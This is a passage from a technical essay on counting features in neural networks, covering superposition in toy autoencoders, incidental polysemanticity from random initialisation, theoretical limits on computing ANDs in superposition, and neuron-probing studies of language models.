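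Correlation also makes it unreliable to count features by the lengths of their directions. When a network suppresses interference with a ReLU, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the features vary together in only a few independent ways, a linear projection can reconstruct them with squared lengths that add up to only m. Prieto and colleagues found that this solution was more common in narrow layers and with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training.

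### Weight decay and the scaling of loss

Weight decay can change the count even when the data stay the same. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar autoencoders with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. With ordinary weight decay, the number of feature directions longer than one half stayed close to the number of dimensions. With negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, all 10,240 were longer than one half.

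The second figure is inflated, because the rule lengthens directions whether or not the decoder can read the features. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted directions longer than 1. There were about m²/2 of these, up to the number of features available, which would be about 450 for a layer of width 30. Their average squared overlap was close to 1/m, near the minimum set by the Welch bound. The less frequent features had shorter directions that overlapped more.

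Their main interest was how the loss falls as the layer gets wider. They made the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that a few features dominate. When the network represents only the most frequent features, the loss comes from the ones it drops and falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), for α above 1. When it represents all of them, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, which average 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. The measured exponent in this second case was approximately

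max{1, 2(α − 1)}

It therefore stays near 1 until α reaches about 1.5, then rises. Liu and colleagues report this pattern as an observation and partially explain it.

They then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so the toy model predicts an exponent of 1. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

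I don't think this match gives us a count of features. It assumes that tokens are features, which fixes n at the vocabulary size the developers chose. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output head, the final matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for each token. That matrix has a row for every token by design, so finding that every row has nonzero length is weak evidence that the layers below pack their own features. Random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

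The fitted exponent has other problems as evidence. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in those layers. Even if overlap were the whole explanation, the exponent would barely depend on the number of features, because once n is much larger than m, the predicted average squared overlap is about 1/m whether the model has 50,000 features or 50 million.

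The toy autoencoders show that ordinary training can pack in more features than there are dimensions, and we can count the features in each one. At a fixed width, the count depends on the sparsity, importance and correlation of the features, and on the loss and weight decay used in training. To predict a language model's count this way, we would need to know how often each of its features occurs and how much each matters to the loss, so we would already need a list of the features we want to count.

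## Shared neurons caused by random initialisation

The toy autoencoders above shared dimensions because sharing lowered the loss. Features can also end up on the same neuron when there is a spare neuron for each of them, simply because of the random weights that training starts from. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, a 2023 research report, Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman and colleagues worked out how often this should happen. For n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n, they predict about n²/(4m) shared neurons. This is the best-known explicit formula for the number of polysemantic neurons in a layer, and they developed the idea further in the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*

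### The model

Lecomte and colleagues started from the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, in which one matrix W both encodes and decodes the features. They removed the biases and trained it only on inputs in which one feature has the value 1 and all the others are 0. They also added an L1 penalty, which charges the network λ times the sum of the absolute values of its activations. When only feature i is on, the activation vector is the feature's direction wᵢ, so the loss over all n inputs is

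L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ. The first term pushes every direction towards length 1, which makes the feature's own output correct. The second penalises positive overlaps, which produce false readings of other features. Negative overlaps cost nothing because the ReLU turns them into zeros.

One good solution gives every feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on one neuron with opposite signs, as in the layer of width 1 that carried two opposed features. Both have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the first. Each neuron in a solution of this kind carries zero, one or two features, because a third would have the same sign as one of the other two and overlap with it positively.

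### How one neuron wins each feature

The starting weights are random numbers with a typical size of 1/√m, which gives every direction a length of order 1. Let wᵢₖ be the weight that connects feature i to neuron k. If we ignore the other features and some constant factors, gradient descent changes the size of this weight at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ

The first part makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, and the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the surviving weights grow, the length of wᵢ approaches 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates more weights until only one is left. The gaps between a feature's nonzero weights all grow by the same factor, so the weights stay in the same order, and the one left belongs to the neuron with the largest starting weight. This is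 called a winner-take-all dynamic.

Lecomte and colleagues also derived how quickly neurons disconnect from a feature. After an initial period, ‖wᵢ‖₁ falls as 1/(λt) with training time t, and the number of neurons still connected to the feature is roughly the square of that. For the values in their simulation, 100,000 neurons and λ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 10,000 connected neurons at t = 1,000, about 100 at t = 10,000, and one at t = 100,000.

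Ignoring the other features is reasonable early in training if there are many more neurons than features. At the start, the total force from interference is of order n/m, while the force that makes the weights grow is of order 1. When m = n, the two forces are of similar size and the argument is looser, although positive overlaps shrink exponentially early on.

### Counting the collisions

Each of the m neurons is equally likely to have a feature's largest starting weight, so the largest starting weights of two given features fall on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of such collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m).

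In half of these, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, which pushes both weights toward zero, the smaller one faster. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, for instance, interference shrinks the first at a rate of 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and the second at 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256. One or both weights soon reach zero, and the neuron is no longer a candidate for the corresponding feature.

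In the other half, the weights have opposite signs. The overlap is negative, the ReLU hides it, and nothing pushes the features apart. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

½ × n(n − 1)/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons (m) | Shared neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of features on a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
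| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

If n is a fixed fraction α of m, about α²/4 of the neurons are shared, however large the layer is. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000. A similar width appears in a lemma about sparse autoencoders in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025). In that lemma, if the autoencoder has at least n² units, each feature very probably has its own unit that is strongly aligned with it from the start.

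Counting pairs should overstate the number of shared neurons when three or more features are assigned to the same one. For example, three features form three pairs. If two of their weights are positive and one is negative, the formula counts two surviving collisions, but at most one neuron is shared. The overcount matters most when m is close to n. Under random assignment, the probability that a neuron receives at least one positive and one negative feature is about (1 − e^(−α/2))². At m = n = 256, this gives about 40 shared neurons, compared with 64 from counting pairs.

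However, the features that lose a same-sign collision move elsewhere, and this can make up the difference. We can treat the layer as 2m places, one positive and one negative on each neuron. If every displaced feature moves to a random free place, the n features end up in a random n of the 2m places. Both places on a given neuron are then filled with probability of about (n/2m)², or α²/4, which matches the original formula. Real displaced features don't move entirely at random, and Lecomte and colleagues say they can't yet predict how often the neuron with the largest starting weight keeps its lead once features interfere.

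### The experiment and other causes of sharing

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted n²/m trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. All the trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1, which left little doubt about which features each neuron represented.

The experiment is good evidence for the formula in this model but weaker evidence about other networks, because few modern networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests looking for winner-take-all dynamics with other causes, such as nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds noise in the neurons as a second cause of incidental sharing, so chance sharing doesn't depend on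 one particular penalty. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers also observed the mechanism in trained models.

The factor of 1/4 is less robust than the mechanism because it relies on neurons that can be negative as well as positive, which lets the output layer tell two features apart by sign. A neuron that applies a ReLU to its own output is never negative, so two features can't share it this way. Lecomte and colleagues also raise the possibility that two features could share such a neuron harmlessly if they never occurred in the same context and the rest of the network used the context to tell them apart. The fraction of collisions that survive would then depend on how well context separates the features, and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly half.

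The number of shared neurons can also depend on the learning rate, as in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), where toy models trained at different rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. In one of these models, the polysemantic neurons together slightly raised the output for nearly every feature. Their contribution started near zero and grew gently with the feature's input value. This helped because the best guess for a feature that might be present is a little above zero. Listing everything that activates such a neuron would turn up many unrelated features, even though they are neither packed into it nor sharing it by accident.

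### Shared neurons without extra features

The formula gives the number of shared neurons, and neurons can be shared even when a layer has no more features than neurons. With 256 features and 256 neurons, it predicts that 64 neurons carry two features each, 128 carry one, and 64 carry none, although there were enough neurons to give each feature its own. The layer's packing degree is 128/256, or 0.5, because only the features on shared neurons count towards it.

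This makes the share of polysemantic neurons hard to interpret. In Lecomte's model, chance alone would produce a layer where a quarter of the neurons each respond to two unrelated features, with only as many features as neurons. With half as many features as neurons, it would produce one shared neuron in 16. The formula assumes there are no more features than neurons (n ≤ m), so it can't give a lower bound above the layer's width.

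Idle neurons might help show why other neurons are shared. If a layer has both shared neurons and neurons that represent no concept, as this one does, a shortage of neurons doesn't fully explain the sharing. But a neuron that looks idle may respond to something the researcher didn't test. Lecomte and colleagues ask whether the trained weights are enough to distinguish chance sharing from forced sharing, or whether we also need to know what happened during training. They also leave open which kind is more common in real networks.

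### Features that occur together

A commenter on the 2023 report objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features are ever on at once. When both features on a shared neuron are on, they cancel. The commenter suggested turning each feature on independently with a reasonable probability, and predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, probably to zero if the probability was high enough and training went on long enough.

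In reply, Lecomte's team accepted that the result is sensitive to this assumption but defended the assumption as fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate in most cases. They agreed that someone should test this, and the commenter wanted to see the model trained with different rates of co-occurrence.

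For two opposed features, the layer of width 1 had an expected error of 2p², while dropping both features would give an error of 2p. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is a hundredth of the error from dropping both, so training has only a weak incentive to separate the pair. At p = 0.1, it is a tenth. The commenter is therefore right that the incentive grows with p, and the authors are right that it is small for rare features.

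The L1 penalty also makes it hard for a feature to leave a shared neuron late in training. To leave, the feature has to grow a weight on a second neuron. When that weight is small, the benefit of separating the pair increases it at a rate proportional to p² times its size, but the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate of about λp. The weight therefore grows only if it already exceeds a threshold of order λ/p. Once the winner-take-all dynamic has reduced it to zero, gradient descent will never separate the pair unless noise raises the weight above the threshold. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while they still have sizeable weights on several neurons.

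The commenter also asked why the model needs the L1 penalty, since two features that are never on together can share a neuron without increasing the loss, with or without it. Lecomte's team replied that without the penalty, every neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature. But the neuron axes would then not be special, so calling a particular neuron polysemantic would mean little. The commenter accepted this.

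Later work examines co-occurrence in sparse autoencoders, where it has a different effect. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an autoencoder's units become polysemantic because features often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present on 90% of inputs occur together on 81% of inputs. A sparse autoencoder is penalised for each active unit, so it can reduce the penalty by using one unit for two features that are usually present together. In Lecomte's model, the features that share a neuron have opposite signs and cancel when they occur together. The newer result therefore doesn't settle the commenter's prediction that co-occurrence reduces sharing, though it seems to contradict it. The prediction needs a test in Lecomte's model.

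### Sharing that recurs across language models

If chance decided which features share a neuron, the combinations should differ from one trained model to the next. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations that recur across two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. For each layer they studied, they used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 units, called latents, each of which is a candidate for a feature. They searched for pairs of latents in one model whose directions overlapped by more than 0.4, whose written descriptions were unrelated, and which had a similar pair in the other model.

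Gong and colleagues found 459,229 such pairs. Some of this structure seemed to carry over to larger models. When they used material associated with one feature of a pair to influence a larger model, its predictions shifted towards the other feature. The effect was larger than with random material for some types of feature, such as locations, but there was no clear difference for several others. They say their results directly challenge the view that polysemanticity is an incidental artefact of training, and they cite Lecomte's work as an example of that view. In their ICLR 2026 conference poster, they state flatly that superposition in large language models is not random.

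The reported overlaps are too large to come from random directions. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, so two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, and an overlap of 0.4 is 11 times that. The number of pairs is less informative, because the 32,768 latents in a single layer form about 537 million pairs and the criteria for matching pairs across models were fairly loose.

Some of the pairs may also be more related than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues asked two language models whether each pair had an indirect connection, and at least one model found a plausible one for 27.7% of the pairs. In a second test, a language model compared a strongly overlapping pair with one whose descriptions were equally unrelated but which overlapped much less. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as the more related one 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One pair linked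 Beethoven with frustration, perhaps because texts about the composer often mention his deafness. Two models that learn from similar text can pick up the same weak associations, and the toy autoencoders gave correlated features similar directions for the same reason.

Shared word forms are another possible source of recurring combinations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including Lecomte's, didn't check whether the inputs that excite a neuron contain the same word. A neuron that fires for river banks and for savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank". Any model trained on English could develop such a neuron, whatever its starting weights.

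Gong and colleagues measured something different from Lecomte's collisions. Their pairs have large positive overlaps, which training removes in Lecomte's model, while the collisions that survive there have an overlap of −1. Their measurements also concern directions in the activation space, and two models could arrange these directions similarly but spread them over their neurons in unrelated ways. They did count the groups of related latents strongly connected to each neuron, and found more than 500 for some neurons. Simple collisions can't account for those, because a neuron in Lecomte's model carries at most two features. This is good evidence that chance doesn't explain all the sharing in language models, but we can't use it to estimate how much is due to chance.

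A more direct test is to train the same model several times from different random weights and compare the neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained this way and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired for the same inputs as a neuron in the other versions. The starting weights therefore strongly influence what individual neurons respond to. But a network with more features than neurons could also pack those features differently in each run, so a low match between runs doesn't show that the sharing was avoidable.

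## How many features a layer can compute

Most of the toy networks above only had to reproduce the features they received. A layer in a real network also has to combine features into new ones, such as "in French and about cooking" from "in French" and "about cooking". Because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width m, a layer has room to store far more of these new features than its neurons and weights can compute.

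The standard example is the logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. A single ReLU neuron computes it exactly:

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If each AND has its own neuron, a layer needs 499,500 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs. When only a few inputs are on at a time, each neuron can help compute several ANDs, so the question is how few neurons the layer needs.

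### A limit from counting tasks

Adler and Shavit derived a limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Suppose we fix n pairs of inputs and want a network to output their n ANDs in whatever order we choose. Each of the n! possible orders is a separate task. The same architecture has to handle all of them, so only its parameters can change from task to task.

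Two different tasks can't use the same parameters, because the network would then give the same outputs for both. The network therefore needs n! different parameter settings, and telling them apart takes at least log₂(n!) bits, which is of order n·log n. Three ANDs have six possible orders, so three bits are enough. A million ANDs need about 18 million bits.

A layer of m neurons that reads from m others has m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are both fixed, the whole network has room for order m² bits. It follows that

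- n features require at least order n·log n parameters and √(n·log n) neurons;
- m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m features.

For m = 4,096, the last expression is about 1.4 million with base-2 logarithms. But the constants make a big difference. Applying the counting argument directly to one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix gives a limit of about 0.9 million ANDs at one bit per weight and about 12 million at 16 bits.

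The limit also holds for networks that make mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on n inputs, each of which turns on exactly one of the chosen pairs. They use these inputs because every AND is 0 on most other inputs with two active features, so a network that always answered 0 would look accurate. To allow errors on a fraction δ of the test inputs, with δ below one half, they keep only a set of orders in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs. The outputs of even a faulty network are then enough to identify the order it was set up for. At least ((1 − 2δ)n)! orders remain, so the lower bound on the number of bits still grows as n·log n.

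### What the limit covers

This is only an upper limit on the number of features, and it applies to a family of tasks. A network designed for one particular order could have that order built into its architecture and need no parameters to specify it. Adler and Shavit state that their theorem gives no minimum for any single function, so it gives none for a trained language model, which is a single function.

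Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. Suppose the same architecture were trained on many rearrangements of one text of t words. If sufficiently different rearrangements always led to sufficiently different models, the architecture would need on the order of t·log t bits of parameters. They don't prove this, and even if proved, it would describe what the architecture can learn, not what one trained model has learned.

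The proof relies heavily on the order of the outputs. If we only care which ANDs the network computes, and allow it some errors, the lower bound drops to order n bits, and the limit on features rises to order m². That version also assumes that the network computes the ANDs of at most half of all possible pairs. If it has to compute every pair, there is only one possible set, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of zero bits.

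Depth and precision matter too. A hundred layers have a hundred times as many weights as one, so a limit that depends on width alone applies only to a fixed number of layers.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the lower limit. It computes any chosen list of n ANDs with on the order of √n·log n neurons when at most two inputs are on. For a million ANDs, the lower limit is about 4,500 neurons and their network uses about 20,000, again using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

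The construction gives each AND a small random set of neurons, called its output channel. Every neuron in the channel receives both of the AND's inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it computes that AND. Channels overlap, so a neuron may also fire when two inputs from different ANDs are on, but this affects only a few neurons in any one channel. The next layer averages over each channel, removes small values with a threshold and encodes the results for the layer after it. Because the final outputs are exact, errors don't build up when several such networks run in sequence.

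An input that belongs to many ANDs would switch on too many neurons. The construction therefore gives any input that appears in more than n^(1/4) of the ANDs (about 32 when n is a million) one reusable set of neurons for all its ANDs. The width also grows with k, the number of active inputs, by a factor of roughly k·2ᵏ, along with a logarithmic factor. At k = 10, k·2ᵏ is already about 10,000.

At m = 4,096, a network with these weights is guaranteed to compute order m²/log² m features, or about 117,000 before constants.

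### Sharing neurons through random connections

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to each input with a small probability q. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of the inputs it connects to are on. To read the AND of A and B, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

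Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and q = 0.1. Each neuron connects to about 100 inputs and takes part in reading about 4,950 ANDs. About 100 neurons connect to both A and B. With three inputs on, their average output is typically:

| Inputs that are on | Average output |
|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 1.10 |
| A and two others | 0.20 |
| Three others | 0.03 |

In the first row, every neuron outputs 1 for the pair, and about a tenth of them output 2 because they also connect to the third input. In the second row, a neuron has a nonzero output only if it connects to one of the other active inputs. In the third, it must connect to at least two. A threshold at one half gives the right answer except for rare combinations in which unusually many of the neurons connect to the wrong inputs. The 10,000 neurons thus support 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron.

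The theorem is stricter, because it requires every reading to be within an error tolerance ε on every input with at most k active features. For r inputs and fixed k, a width of order log⁸ r/ε² is enough. Shi and colleagues note that log₂⁸ r is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. One neuron per AND would take 5 × 10¹¹, so sharing neurons requires fewer in that case. For 1,000 inputs, however, the expression gives 97 million, nearly 200 times more than one neuron per AND. The expression describes how the width grows but can't be used to estimate the width of a real layer.

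If the inputs are in superposition, the sufficient width grows roughly as √r. Since r inputs form about r²/2 pairs, the number of neurons then grows only as the fourth root of the number of ANDs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit because computing every AND is one fixed task, so the layer doesn't have to encode which ANDs to compute. The weights that pick out each AND are in the readout, which has a row for every AND and isn't counted in the layer's width.

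Some recent papers also give much smaller widths because they count something other than neurons. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a vector must be for threshold units to read every AND from it. For a million inputs with ten active, their formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on the units' bias and on whether we require the expected number of errors to vanish or only every output to be right with high probability. But each AND has its own threshold unit, so the layer that computes them still has 5 × 10¹¹ neurons.

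Errors from approximate readings accumulate across the layers of a deep network. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with layers that push each feature back towards 0 or 1. They find that when the number of active features is fixed, networks of width m can emulate circuits with about m^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. At m = 4,096, that is about 262,000 features per layer.

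### Random networks make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues also proved that if a layer is wide enough and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, all the pairwise ANDs can be read from it without designing or training the weights.

For A and B, we can sort the neurons into two groups by whether their weights for the two inputs have the same sign. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only A and B are on. Same-sign weights reinforce each other, so the neurons in that group have an average output of about 0.80 after the ReLU. In the other group the weights partly cancel, and the average is about 0.33. If only A is on, both groups average about 0.40. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's gives about 0.47 when both inputs are on and 0 when only one is. Dividing by 0.47 turns these values into 1 and 0. Other active inputs add noise,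 which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

An experimenter who trained a probe for each of the 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 inputs could therefore find all of them in a wide enough random layer, even though the network has learned nothing and uses none of them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Samuel Marks's observation that probes can read arbitrary combinations of concepts in language models, such as "exactly one of these two is true". They also warn that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders may be readable without playing any part in the model's computation. Successful probes alone therefore can't establish a lower bound on the number of features a network uses.

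Training doesn't necessarily replace the random arrangement with a tidier one. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to output all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Hänni's construction leaves most connections at zero, but the trained networks used all of them. A typical neuron had a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest, so it contributed to every AND. This happened even when there were enough neurons for each AND to have its own. Newgas's approximate analysis suggests this is because, when few inputs are on, averaging over more neurons reduces the noise by more than the extra connections add.

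When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well lowered the loss by only a constant factor, so much of what we might call learned computation in this network was available before training.

### Fifty neurons and 100 functions

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to have an example of a trained network that computed more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with only a few inputs nonzero at a time. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A connection that bypassed the neurons supplied the x, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

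The obvious baseline is to give 50 functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better. Braun and colleagues called the result "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

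Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The inputs entered a 1,000-dimensional space along random directions that overlapped slightly, so the connection around the neurons mixed a little of each input into the outputs for the others. They showed that this was equivalent to training the 50 neurons on a different target:

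ReLU(x) + Mx

Here x is the list of all 100 inputs and M is a matrix that describes the mixing. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued without the term, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. Stronger mixing increased the advantage over the baseline up to a point. The neurons mostly worked along the 50 directions that M favoured.

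Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the network uses the mixing. A solution they built from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation that the low loss came from 50 neurons computing 100 functions.

### A trained code with shared neurons

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the connection around the neurons, which eliminated the mixing term. When trained with the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others, but when trained with the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well.

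The exponent in the loss affects whether it is better to concentrate error on one function or spread it across several. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.8 on one function and none on another, while a second solution has an error of 0.6 on both. If errors are squared, the first solution has the lower loss, 0.64 compared with 0.72. If they are raised to the fourth power, the second has the lower loss, 0.26 compared with 0.41. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to a shared solution.

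In the trained network, each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. The input weights fall into two clear groups, around 0.34 for the neurons a function uses and −0.02 for the rest. The output layer reads each function from nearly the same neurons that encode it. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one function onto the neurons of another, the network's largest output was always the second function's. Ignoring half the functions gives 28 times the trained network's loss, and a random network has 56 times its loss, so the ability to read functions from random layers can't account for the result.

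This demonstrates that 50 neurons compute 100 features, or two per neuron. (Adding up the functions on each neuron would give about 545, because that counts each function once for every neuron it uses.) The experimenters chose the functions, so they are certainly distinct. The decoder is the network's own output layer, and changing the activations changes the output as predicted. Few other counts in this field meet all of these conditions.

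However, when a single input is on, the network returns only about 81% of the correct value, because lower outputs reduce interference with the other functions. This alone lowers R² by about 0.04, so all 100 functions would fail if the tolerance were stricter than that. The detailed evidence also comes from one small network. A larger version with 500 neurons and 1,000 functions spread its errors evenly too, but the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

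Other small networks have learned related codes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found output channels like those of the 2024 construction in networks trained on logical formulas. As the formulas grew, the networks no longer had room for the channels, and their accuracy broke down. *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a network that had to report which of its inputs were active. The network seems to mark each input with a small set of neurons that other inputs also use, though its mechanism is only partly understood.

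Borobia and colleagues also found that the choice of loss matters. They trained 400 small networks with widths up to 400 and calculated how many features could be active before a linear rule could no longer recover some feature. Under squared error, this happened at a single active feature. Under fourth-power error, the threshold rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. All 400 networks learned the same family of tasks, and language models train on neither loss, so we can't predict from these results how much neurons in language models share computation.

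Language models provide some indirect evidence. If a model computes in superposition, it should correct small errors along its feature directions differently from errors in other directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of language models and measured how the effect depended on direction, summarising the response with an exponent. An exponent of 2 would allow the model to treat at most m directions specially, while a higher one removes that limit. They measured exponents above 2 for directions from sparse autoencoders and about 2 for random directions. This is consistent with a model that protects more than m features, but we can't infer their number from the exponent.

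## Concepts found by testing neurons in language models

The most direct way to get a lower bound for a language model is to choose some concepts, test which neurons respond to them, and count the concepts that at least one neuron responds to.

### Patterns per neuron

An early count, now mainly of historical interest, used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten neurons from each layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. For each neuron, they ran the model on every sentence in its training data, cut off after each word in turn, and kept the 25 fragments that activated the neuron most. A graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

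The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly repeated words in the lower layers, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

A layer of this model has 4,096 neurons, so an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron would make nearly 15,000 patterns. But several neurons may share a pattern, and one neuron's patterns may be related. The 25 fragments are also a tiny sample of those that activate a neuron. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron must fire on millions of fragments.

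The count also depends on the rules given to the annotators. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 50 random neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a more recent model. One annotator read the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly and had to put the neuron in a single category. Six neurons responded to something superficial, such as a particular word, eight responded to a broader concept, and 36 had no clear pattern. A neuron with four patterns, each in a few texts, would add four patterns to the count under Geva's rules but might well be classed as "no clear pattern" under Ye's.

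*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority of them.

### Sparse probes

We can also start from a concept and search for its neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has some property, and a sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. The researchers tested over 100 yes-or-no properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech, and the occupations of famous people.

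They also tested 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose two words mean something different on their own. For each one, they looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not on phrases containing only one of the words. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched ten billion tokens for the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, 16 were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those examples would have missed nearly all the other phrases it fired on.

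Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons for "social security" in one layer. Other inputs can activate each neuron more strongly than "social security", but the sum of all three separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. For example, suppose that "social security" gives 1 on each neuron, while any other phrase gives at most 2 on one neuron and 0 on the others. No single neuron is reliable, but the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Activations from different two-word phrases never add up, because two such phrases can't end at the same word.

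Individual neurons seem to matter as units. Single neurons predicted the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, which we wouldn't expect if the directions of the model's features were unrelated to the neuron axes.

Other neurons seemed to have only one meaning, such as one that fired almost only on French text. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron's output at zero, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with little change on other text. This shows that the model uses the feature. The effect may be weaker in the larger model because it has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, and some of the others can do the same job.

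Even so, Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and a random sample of text would probably miss a second feature if it were rare enough.

### Packed features or finer ones

Gurnee and colleagues say that showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons, which they don't do. Even their smallest model has 2,048 neurons per layer, about 20 times the number of properties they tested.

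They do argue that there must be more features than neurons, because GPT-3 can probably identify more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). A model has to recognise that several word fragments together form a particular name, and they think it would be impossible to do this for so many people just by adding up the fragments' vectors. This is plausible, but the estimate covers everyone the model can identify, without separating people who have a feature of their own from those the model identifies by combining more general features.

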